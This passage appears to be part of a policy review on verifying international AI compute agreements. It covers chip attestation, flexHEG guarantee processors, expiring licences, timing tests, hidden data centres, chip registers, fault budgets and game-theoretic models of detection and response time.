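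Each chip holds its own secret key, but Nvidia signs the firmware and supplies the list of genuine chips' public keys. If the US government ordered Nvidia to add one false key to the list, an ordinary computer with the matching secret key could sign convincing reports about work that no H100 did. Nvidia could also sign firmware that misreports. China would struggle to detect this because the firmware is closed, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese vendor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

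Attestation also covers too little for most treaty rules. In 2025 Nvidia's version worked only within a single server, while large training runs use thousands of servers. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 keeps no sealed log of past work, and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge the chip's usage counters. The owner can also run other software without requesting a report. Researchers have published practical physical attacks on commercial enclaves, the protected areas that produce these reports. Nvidia says its confidential-computing mode is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks.

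Petrie and Aarne think attestation may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They see it as a stopgap for agreements between states, where it needs support from tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the trusted vendor with a design that every party can examine. In this system, called flexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" whose design is public. Data and instructions enter and leave through this processor, which can check the chip's work, encrypt the results and sign statements about them.

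The processors can combine detailed statements into a less revealing one. Three of them might each sign a count of the operations their chips contributed to a model, and a fourth could add up the counts and sign only a statement that the total was below the agreed limit. The verifier learns about as much as it would from a zero-knowledge proof, but has to trust the hardware.

The enclosure must detect anyone who tries to open it. One option is to embed a fine conducting mesh in the walls and constantly measure its electrical properties, which a drill would change. If the system detected tampering, it would erase its secret keys, and could also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors through it. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. Cooling is difficult because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or liquid could also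 admit a tool. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside.

The guarantee processor can be much smaller than the chip it monitors. To spot-check the arithmetic of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would ideally have about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for the processor, because other manufacturers can supply a replacement card and traffic between servers already passes through the card. They estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, compared with 3% for the faster links between neighbouring chips.

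The processor's firmware can also contain a ruleset that defines what the chip may do. The firmware accepts a new ruleset only if enough members of a named group have signed it. The group could be just the owner, or several states, a fixed number of which must agree. Adjusting one figure within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole ruleset, and an update can change who must approve later updates.

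### Counting the operations in a training run

If a treaty limits each training run to $10^{26}$ operations, a counter on each chip is not enough, because a run uses many chips and adding up their counters can count the same work twice. Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with two chips. The first does 2,000 operations and sends its result to the second, which does 1,000 more and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

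Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced the data it holds. In the example, the first chip's log would list 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the other. Chips attach their logs to the data they send, and the receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log and keeps the higher figure for each chip already listed. A log covering a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

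With 100,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, the run reaches the limit after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^5 \times 10^{15}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 11.6 days. If the chips enforce the rule, they stop there. If they only verify it, the state can carry on, but it can no longer get a signed statement that the run stayed within the limit.

A state could most obviously get round the limit by saving the unfinished model, loading it again as if it were new data and restarting the count. To prevent this, the processors hash all incoming data. They accept a large file only if an auditor has confirmed that it is ordinary human-made data, or if there is proof, for example in a public blockchain, that its hash already existed three months earlier. A state cannot commit to a half-trained model until that model exists, so each restart adds a three-month wait. Reaching $10^{27}$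 operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months in total. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months. The chips could work on other models in the meantime, so the rule delays any one model much more than it slows a state's whole programme.

The processors also accept small amounts of unexplained data, and log the total so that it cannot build up unnoticed. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train several models separately, each within the limit, and combine them into one larger system. A chip training one of the models has no straightforward way to detect the others. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to perform worse than a single model of the same size, and suggest setting the limit lower to account for this workaround.

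Other rules are harder to turn into a program. A chip that searches software for security flaws does the same work whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

### Verifying compliance or blocking violations

An agreement that only requires verification can use a weaker enclosure. The prover may be able to open it, but if opening it leaves marks, inspectors will find them, and a covert adversary will not take that risk. If the chip itself has to block forbidden work, the enclosure must also withstand a state that no longer minds being caught, so it has to disable the chip before the state can remove the rules.

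If such an enclosure existed, blocking would stop terrorists and other groups that do not fear retaliation. It would also prevent a state from leaving the agreement overnight, because its existing chips would still enforce the rules. The state would first have to make or obtain chips without the guarantee processor, which would give other states time to react.

One state could secretly find a flaw that frees many of its chips at once. Its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and the state could refuse to sign any change that released them. In an agreement that only verifies, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the violation, because nothing would block their own chips.

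*International Security Applications* uses a simple model of a race between two powers to compare the options. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth $W$, and losing or a shared catastrophe is worth nothing. If $D$ is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe and $q$ is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win, cheating pays only if

$$W(1-D)\,q > 1$$

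With $W = 1.5$ and $D = 0.1$, the cheater would need at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection should keep $q$ closer to 50%, which is why *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable. The result depends heavily on $W$, which nobody can measure. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance makes cheating worthwhile. Verification alone would also not be enough if a few hours of unrestricted computing could decide the race, though this is implausible for now according to the analysis.

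States could also combine the two approaches. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily locks its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and the chips confirm this to the other side. Each state could renew its commitment well before it expired, so a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

### Licences that expire unless renewed

A chip's owner controls what reaches it, and could block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence, a signed permission that lasts for perhaps three months. If no new licence arrives before the old one expires, the chip stops. The licence can be delivered by any route, including on a disk, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

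This is a form of timed release in which the signatories grant permission a few months at a time. A sealed record stays closed if its key holders disappear, and licensed chips stop working if the signatories of the licence do.

Ansari describes an earlier design by Petrie that spreads the lock across the AI chip itself. Thousands of small security blocks each control some essential circuitry. Each block produces a fresh random number for the licence, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design has no single lock to break, but the blocks are exposed across the chip's whole surface, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect each block against physical attack. In a milder scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, a chip without a licence would keep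 running at 1% of its normal speed.

The licence period also sets how quickly a new rule takes effect, because a state that dislikes an update can keep following the old rules until its current licences run out. In three months, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete nearly eight runs of $10^{26}$ operations. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but make renewal more of a burden. The chip needs a reliable clock to measure the licence period. If it counted its own computing cycles instead, the owner could leave it idle and save up permission for later.

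### Who could withhold a renewal

If one government alone issued the licences, it could shut down another country's data centres by not issuing new ones. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, and points out that even the IAEA cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely. The power would be most dangerous if the state holding it had secretly freed its own chips from the licence requirement, because it could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign licences.

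One answer is to set different signature requirements for new rules and for extensions of old ones. Each of the main powers or blocs, called approvers, would have to sign a new ruleset, so none could impose rules on the others. Extending the current rules would take fewer signatures, so that a dispute would not stop every chip. This table shows how the number of signatures required affects the outcome with three approvers.

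| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Who can secretly keep old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | All three together |

The last column matters when the approvers have agreed on stricter rules. One of them could sign the new ruleset in public, then secretly extend the old one and use it in some of its own data centres. As with key holders for sealed records, protecting against one abuse makes the other easier. Two rivals with no third approver do not have the middle option, so either each can shut down the other's chips or each can extend the old rules alone.

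Attestation can reduce the problem of secret extensions. Each chip can report which ruleset it is using, and can be built never to return to an earlier one. A state might still claim that some chips were lost in transit and so could not report. The approvers could refuse licences for those chips, so a state that lied would lose the use of them.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that when a chip's licence expires, it should fall back to a permanent basic ruleset that still lets small clusters run anything and larger ones run approved models. This would limit the harm that any approver could do by refusing to sign. But nobody could force owners to install fixes to these rules, so any loophole might last as long as the chips. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could include the fallback safely.

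Quorum control, in which several parties must approve a training run, is still mostly an idea, and Ansari found no prototype of it. It is also unsettled who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one failed to answer.

### The dispute over mutually trusted silicon

Under the flexHEG proposal, engineers from the rival states would go through the design together and justify each choice, which would make it hard to slip in a hidden weakness. An international body would watch the factories, test the finished devices and take some of them apart to compare with the published design. The devices would then go to customers at random, so that a state could not arrange to buy a batch it had sabotaged.

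*International Security Applications* suggests examining one device in a thousand. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

This offers some protection against secret training runs, which would need many compromised chips. But a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and the chance of finding it this way is only 0.1%.

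If rivals cannot agree on one processor, each enclosure could contain two, one made by each side, and lock whenever their outputs differ. Each side would then have to trust only its own processor and the part that compares the outputs. That part could sit inside two enclosures, one built by each side. The extra processor might raise the security system's cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Either side could still sabotage the other's computing by making its own processor give a different output.

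Sceptics can point out that three decades of nuclear research, cited by Cankaya, produced only extremely simple trusted chips. A guarantee processor is simple compared with an AI chip, but it would have to encrypt fast network traffic, check calculations and accept new software for years while in the prover's hands. Cankaya's network taps avoid this problem because they need no shared processor.

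Petrie and Aarne concede much of this in their work on flexHEG. They write that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although nobody outside government knows what this would cost per device, and that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. But they argue that a state would find it difficult to break into a large share of the chips in a data centre without being noticed.

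Ansari's taxonomy supports that reply up to a point. Even a state with a specialised laboratory has to attack chips one at a time, and attacking thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that reliably shows tampering, the standard the IAEA applies, rather than hardware that nobody can break. On this view, the more serious threat is a weakness that a state inserts during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run, so supervising the factories is at least as important as the enclosure.

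Tamper evidence would be enough for an agreement that only verifies compliance and gives inspectors regular access. Chips that must make a determined state follow the rules would need more than that. On this point the sceptics have the stronger case, because no public test has shown an enclosure that can do so.

None of the mechanisms is ready for a treaty, although some are much closer than others. Ansari's ratings reflect what researchers have published and not new tests:

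| Mechanism | Rating in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that can resist a state | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG statements about past work | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. But they estimated that chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development after a manufacturer started work. If a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, the new chips would displace the older ones around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Equipment added to existing chips would be faster to deploy but easier to remove.

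### Testing a chip without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the verifier can trust neither the server nor the AI chip in it. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number and times the answer. If the chip is also busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. They use four kinds of test:

- a search for an input whose hash falls below a set value, which occupies many parts of the chip at once
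- a long chain of squarings, as in a time-lock puzzle
- the multiplication of large matrices, which makes up more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models
- the hashing of data that should be in the chip's own memory, which takes longer if the chip has to fetch them from elsewhere

The verifier repeats a test many times and compares the average with a limit. For example, if a free chip should answer within two seconds on average, a higher average is a sign that something else is using it. Monfared and colleagues ran such tests alongside realistic work, including language models answering requests, and found that the delays revealed patterns of use.

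These measurements provide clues, not proof. A late answer shows that a chip is busy, but not what it is computing. A prover might also pause its secret work during a test or pass the puzzle to a spare chip, though random timing and a tight deadline would make both harder. The tests use electricity and take computing time away from legitimate work. Still, the method could help inspectors decide which machines to examine first, and it doesn't require the states to agree on whose chips to trust.

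## Chips and data centres that were never declared

A verifier can time a chip's answers only if it knows the chip exists, and every other scheme described so far has the same limit. A hidden data centre has no taps on its cables and no logging firmware in its chips, so it produces no hashes for the verifier to challenge.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four tasks: checking that declared computing happened as described, checking that it obeyed the rules, ruling out secret work on declared chips, and ruling out hidden chips. Hashes, replays, taps and proofs help with the first three tasks but hardly at all with the fourth.

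A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. If a verifier would catch 99% of false records but only 20% of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught.

### Following chips from the factory

Following chips from the factory is easier than searching the world for the buildings that contain them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of which have no AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They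 think no state could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today, though this may change if simpler chips become good enough.

Inspectors at the factory would record each chip's serial number and first owner, and each owner would be responsible for the chip until they registered its sale. In Shavit's version, the last recorded holder would be blamed for any missing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes giving each chip a cryptographic identifier and having customs officers check shipments against the register. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cautions that it is still unclear how to add a physical identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

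A register shows where each chip should be, but someone still has to check that it is there. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology but does require a great deal of access. Or the chips could report their own locations. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the key and letting another device answer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state, and in 2024 they expected better ones to take at least two years.

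### Searching for the building

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At the chip speed Shavit assumes, such a site would perform $10^{25}$ operations in 23 days and $10^{26}$ in 231 days. A state could link 20 of these sites to train one model on 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than using a single site.

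Satellite images can reveal a large building but may not show whether it contains AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an attempt to catalogue the largest AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company documents, which located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Sales data linked 15.7 million chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, had no known owner. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better, since the cataloguing effort relied on public sources and looked only for large sites.

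A state can also disguise a site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that it could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant so that its electricity use does not stand out.

The seabed would be a difficult place to hide a large data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a training run on 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Power and cooling would be manageable, and heat sensors would probably not detect the site except in calm, shallow water. Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour,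 and technicians could not reach inside a sealed capsule to make repairs. The state would also need one of the 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay suitable power cables, and other governments can track those ships. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised sites more likely.

### Trade records, informants and inspections

Building a hidden data centre also leaves traces in trade records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with chip smuggling. Comparing trade records can reveal a large flow of hardware, but not where it went. The method also fails if a state makes its own chips. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide purchases behind shell companies.

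People who work at a hidden site can reveal its location. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A verifier could offer rewards for information and hold regular private meetings with employees, so that they don't have to find a safe way to make contact. But a state could run a secret project with a small group of carefully vetted people and watch them closely. Such a project will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

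If a tip or a satellite image raises suspicion, the verifier can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site of its choice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such visits. An inspector inside the building can recognise a cluster far too small for a satellite to identify. But inspections need a lead, as did the test for undeclared sites in the North Korean escrow, and a state can refuse entry. Inspectors should also look for secret rooms in declared data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest visiting during construction, as the IAEA does to check the design of nuclear facilities.

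### The six approaches

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as useful extras, because a careful state could evade them. They propose six largely independent approaches, each of which could in principle cover all four verification tasks. The table shows how each would deal with hidden hardware.

| Approach | Answer to hidden hardware | What is missing or uncertain |
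|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips refuse forbidden work wherever they are | Well-tested designs, and their adoption in leading chips |
| Network taps | Inspectors track chips from the factory | Suitable taps, software to analyse the traffic, and trusted clusters |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Sealed servers refuse forbidden work | Suitable sensors, models of normal power use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
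| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictory answers expose a hidden site | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking expose a hidden site | Unclear effectiveness, and other states cannot easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors cannot find a hidden site on their own, so Baker and colleagues pair them with chip tracking and sealed servers. Either of these additions would work with either taps or sensors.

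The six approaches are not fully independent for this task. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips help only after someone has located the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. The last three approaches all depend heavily on what the same group of people know, so a state can weaken all three by keeping its secret project small.

The human approaches could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work. Some of the hardware would also be expensive to replace if it proved insecure. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

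### A sealed register of chips

A central register would show a rival where every chip is. A state could instead keep its own register as a Merkle tree and reveal single entries on request. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a state has received 1,000,000 chips from factories that both sides monitor, and the verifier has a list of their serial numbers. The state assigns each chip a leaf in a hash tree, at a position fixed by the chip's serial number. Each leaf commits to the chip's location and status, using its own nonce. A tree of 20 levels has room for 1,048,576 leaves, and each opening takes 640 bytes of hashes. The state gives the verifier a new top hash every month and must register any move of a chip before it takes place.

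Suppose the state secretly takes 5,000 chips from Site 12, which is supposed to hold 20,000, and leaves their entries unchanged. The verifier has two ways to discover this:

- **Random checks.** It draws serial numbers from the factories' list, and the state must open each entry and show the chip. Because 0.5% of the chips are missing, 100 checks have a 39% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and 1,000 checks have a 99% chance.
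- **A found chip.** A technician defects from the hidden site and brings a chip along. Its entry says "Site 12". The state claims that the technician stole it from there, so the verifier asks to see ten other chips registered at Site 12, chosen at random. A quarter of that site's chips are missing, so this has a 94% chance of exposing the state.

The verifier picks chips from the factories' list, not from the state's own declaration, so leaving a chip out is as risky as giving a false location for it. The state could hide chips better by taking a few from every site, so that finding one would not point to a single site with a large gap.

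If inspectors find a chip whose number is not on any factory's list, someone must have made it in secret or acquired it before tracking began. The missing entry is itself a violation, so the verifier does not need to know what the chip was computing. A state could copy a registered chip's number onto a hidden one, but then inspectors could find two chips with the same number.

The checks also reveal locations. In 1,000 random openings, a site with 10,000 chips would almost certainly appear, but a site with 500 would have only a 39% chance of appearing. The register therefore hides small military sites better than large data centres, which satellites can probably see anyway.

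### Chips that no factory list covers

Chips sold before tracking begins are the largest gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A government that secretly gathered 1% of those 660,000 would have more than enough for the 5,000-chip site described earlier. An agreement could promise not to penalise states that declare smuggled chips, but a state planning to cheat would have little reason to declare them.

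The United States now allows some AI chip exports to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a rule introduced in January 2026 could permit exports of up to one million chips. Licensed sales at least leave a record with the seller's government.

Nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many AI chips exist. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world's AI computing power by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was equal to the capacity of about 200 sites with 5,000 chips each. A treaty would need manufacturers' sales records, along with declarations that inspectors could check.

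Inspectors at factories in Taiwan would never see Huawei's chips, which probably account for about a quarter of the AI computing power that China is acquiring in 2026. Tracking those chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories too. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of chip-printing machines. If a factory reported much less than that, inspectors would have a reason to ask where the rest had gone.

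### When less hardware is enough

As training becomes more efficient, smaller amounts of hidden hardware matter. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The work that new chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 150 megawatts today would need less than 10 in under two years, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites will fail before monitoring known ones does, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

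However, old chips provide a shrinking share of total computing power. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold before a register began would provide about 40% of all AI computing power after one year and 16% after two. A treaty that slowed chip production would also slow this decline.

A hidden stock of old chips would therefore become less useful for overtaking the leading developers, but more useful for reaching any fixed level of ability. This makes a permanent ban on a particular ability much harder to verify than limits on the most advanced systems. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced AI, so that states can understand new abilities and prepare defences before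 they spread.

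## After a failed check: attribution, response time and the enforcing body

A hash, a replay or a register of chips can show that a state's records do not match its conduct, but it cannot stop the forbidden work or take back what the state gained from it. Other governments have to do that, and a state considering cheating will think about how they are likely to react.

### When cheating does not pay

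Many of the schemes described so far assume a covert adversary. Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and turns it into a condition. The prospect of detection deters a state if

$$P \times L > G$$

where $P$ is the chance that others catch it, $L$ is what getting caught costs it, and $G$ is what it expects to gain by cheating.

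Suppose a state would gain 10 arbitrary units from forbidden work and, if caught, lose 40 through sanctions and reduced trade. To hide the work, it has to falsify 0.01% of its records, and the verifier makes 3,200 random challenges a month. The chance of detection in one month is about 27%, so the expected loss is 11, slightly more than the gain. If the state cheats every month, the chance that the verifier catches it at least once in a year is 98%. A single failure exposes a covert attacker, whereas an open one can keep trying. However, Cankaya's draft points out that the state can build a copy of the verification system, practise in secret, and use only the attacks that work reliably.

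Cryptography can raise $P$, but $L$ depends on whether other governments believe the evidence and are willing to act on it. If the state thinks there is only an even chance that they will, its expected loss falls to about 5.5 and cheating becomes worthwhile.

The condition fails altogether if the forbidden work would give the state a decisive lead. If that lead is worth 200, even certain detection costs the state only 40, and no number of challenges will deter it. A penalty of more than 200 would, but rivals may be unable to impose one on a state that has already pulled ahead of them. The alternative is to catch the state early enough to deny it the lead. In that case it gets $G$ only if it escapes detection, and the verifier needs

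$$P > \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{200}{240} \approx 83\%$$

That takes about 18,000 challenges instead of 3,200 if 0.01% of the records are false. The response must also come before the lead becomes decisive, which leaves little time to argue about what the evidence means.

### Fraud, fault or software error

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. Cankaya's draft lists three possibilities: an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a computer's memory, and an error by the inspection software in an unusual case. A state that can always blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

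A record that does not match its hash has few innocent explanations other than damaged storage, and an agreement can make that excuse less plausible by requiring a second copy. A replay that gives a different result is much harder to interpret, because hardware sometimes makes errors even when its operator is honest.

The two sides could therefore agree on a fault budget, a number of failures they will tolerate before they start an investigation. Cankaya proposes one for the verifier's machines, because deliberate failures could leak information. A budget could also cover the prover's replays. Suppose one honest replay in 10,000 fails because of a fault, and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges in each monthly round. The table shows how often different states would exceed the budget in one round.

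| Failures tolerated per round | Honest state | State falsifying 0.02% of records | State falsifying 0.1% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 97% |
| One | 4% | 25% | 87% |
| Two | 0.4% | 7% | 68% |

Tolerating two failures protects the honest state almost completely, but a state that knows the budget can keep its cheating small enough to stay within it most of the time. A limit on the yearly total makes this harder. If the agreement also allows no more than eight failures in 12 rounds, an honest state has less than a 2% chance of exceeding the yearly limit, while the state that falsifies 0.02% has an 81% chance. However, the evidence may take most of a year to build up.

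These figures depend on knowing the honest fault rate, so Cankaya wants tests beforehand to find out what typically causes false alarms. Without these tests, a state could exaggerate its fault rate during negotiations to get a larger budget.

Once a state exceeds the budget, the investigators need more information than the original check gave them. Cankaya's draft calls for an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage, until the investigation can attribute the failure to error or malice. It leaves the stages open, but they might look like this:

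1. The sealed facility repeats the replay. If the failure disappears, the fault was probably in the facility.
2. If the failure remains, the prover supplies neighbouring records from the same server. A faulty chip should cause errors in unrelated jobs, whereas fraud is more likely to follow one model or one customer.
3. Inspectors remove the suspect chip and test it in a laboratory.
4. A joint team reads the disputed record itself.

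Repeating the replay can't resolve every honest error. If a bit flipped during the original computation, the committed record contains a wrong answer, and every correct replay will disagree with it. In that case, the pattern across neighbouring records matters more than the failed record itself.

The later stages also reveal more of the prover's secrets, so a verifier could be tempted to dispute harmless errors to reach those stages. A guilty prover would have a reason to delay. Deadlines would help limit such delays if the agreement counted a missed deadline as a failed check.

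### How long the other side has to respond

The United States faced the problem of timing when it negotiated the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with the Soviet Union. A 1989 US government assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses this assessment as a precedent for its economic model of a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower.

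In the model, the follower is six months behind when both countries stop improving their AI. If it secretly resumes, it advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share $\delta$ of the gap each month. The second source dries up as the follower gets closer to a leader that is standing still. Catching up therefore takes longer than six months. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the time needed to close a gap $G_0$ is

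$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

When knowledge from the leader accounts for about 80% of the follower's initial progress, this comes to 12 months.

Both countries keep buying chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every 12. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore has twice the research capacity, although it is no closer to the leader. In the simplified formula, doubling $a$ cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts it to 5.1. The full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 after two.

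To keep its lead, the leader has to detect the breach and restart its own programme within that time. If detection takes $D$ months and restarting takes $\ell$, the condition is

$$D+\ell < T$$

unless the pause is due to end sooner. A rule that gives inspectors up to a year to find a violation might look adequate on the day of signing. But if the follower starts cheating a year later and the inspectors need ten months, they will find out after it has overtaken the leader.

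This is a serious objection to relying on delayed opening. A training log that opens after two years can prove a state cheated, but in this example the state would have caught up long before. Even a delay of three months would use up more than half of the 5.74 months available after two years, and investigators would need some of the rest. If the verifier had another way to detect a violation quickly, a state could still seal the details for years. The delayed records would then be used to settle disputes and justify later penalties.

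Gan also calculates whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time. If the other side does answer in time, the cheater gets the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance $p$ of a timely finding satisfies

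$$1.0\,p + 3.2\,(1-p) \le 2.5$$

or $p \ge 32\%$. Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection. But at 32%, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

As the catch-up time shrinks, monitoring has to produce findings faster to keep the same 32% chance:

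| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 18.9, each country's payoff from cooperating falls to 1.0, the same as from racing, so neither has a reason to keep paying for monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperating would still be better than racing at month 31.8. After that, the time left in the planned 36-month pause would be shorter than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before being overtaken. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

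The response also has to be one a government would carry out. Here the leader gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather fall behind than race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research makes the threat believable again after 6.1 months, but the countries stop being willing to pay for monitoring at month 10.4.

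These dates should not be read as forecasts, because the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind the payoffs. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of AI first after the pause ended. The result is more worrying if even a temporary lead could be decisive.

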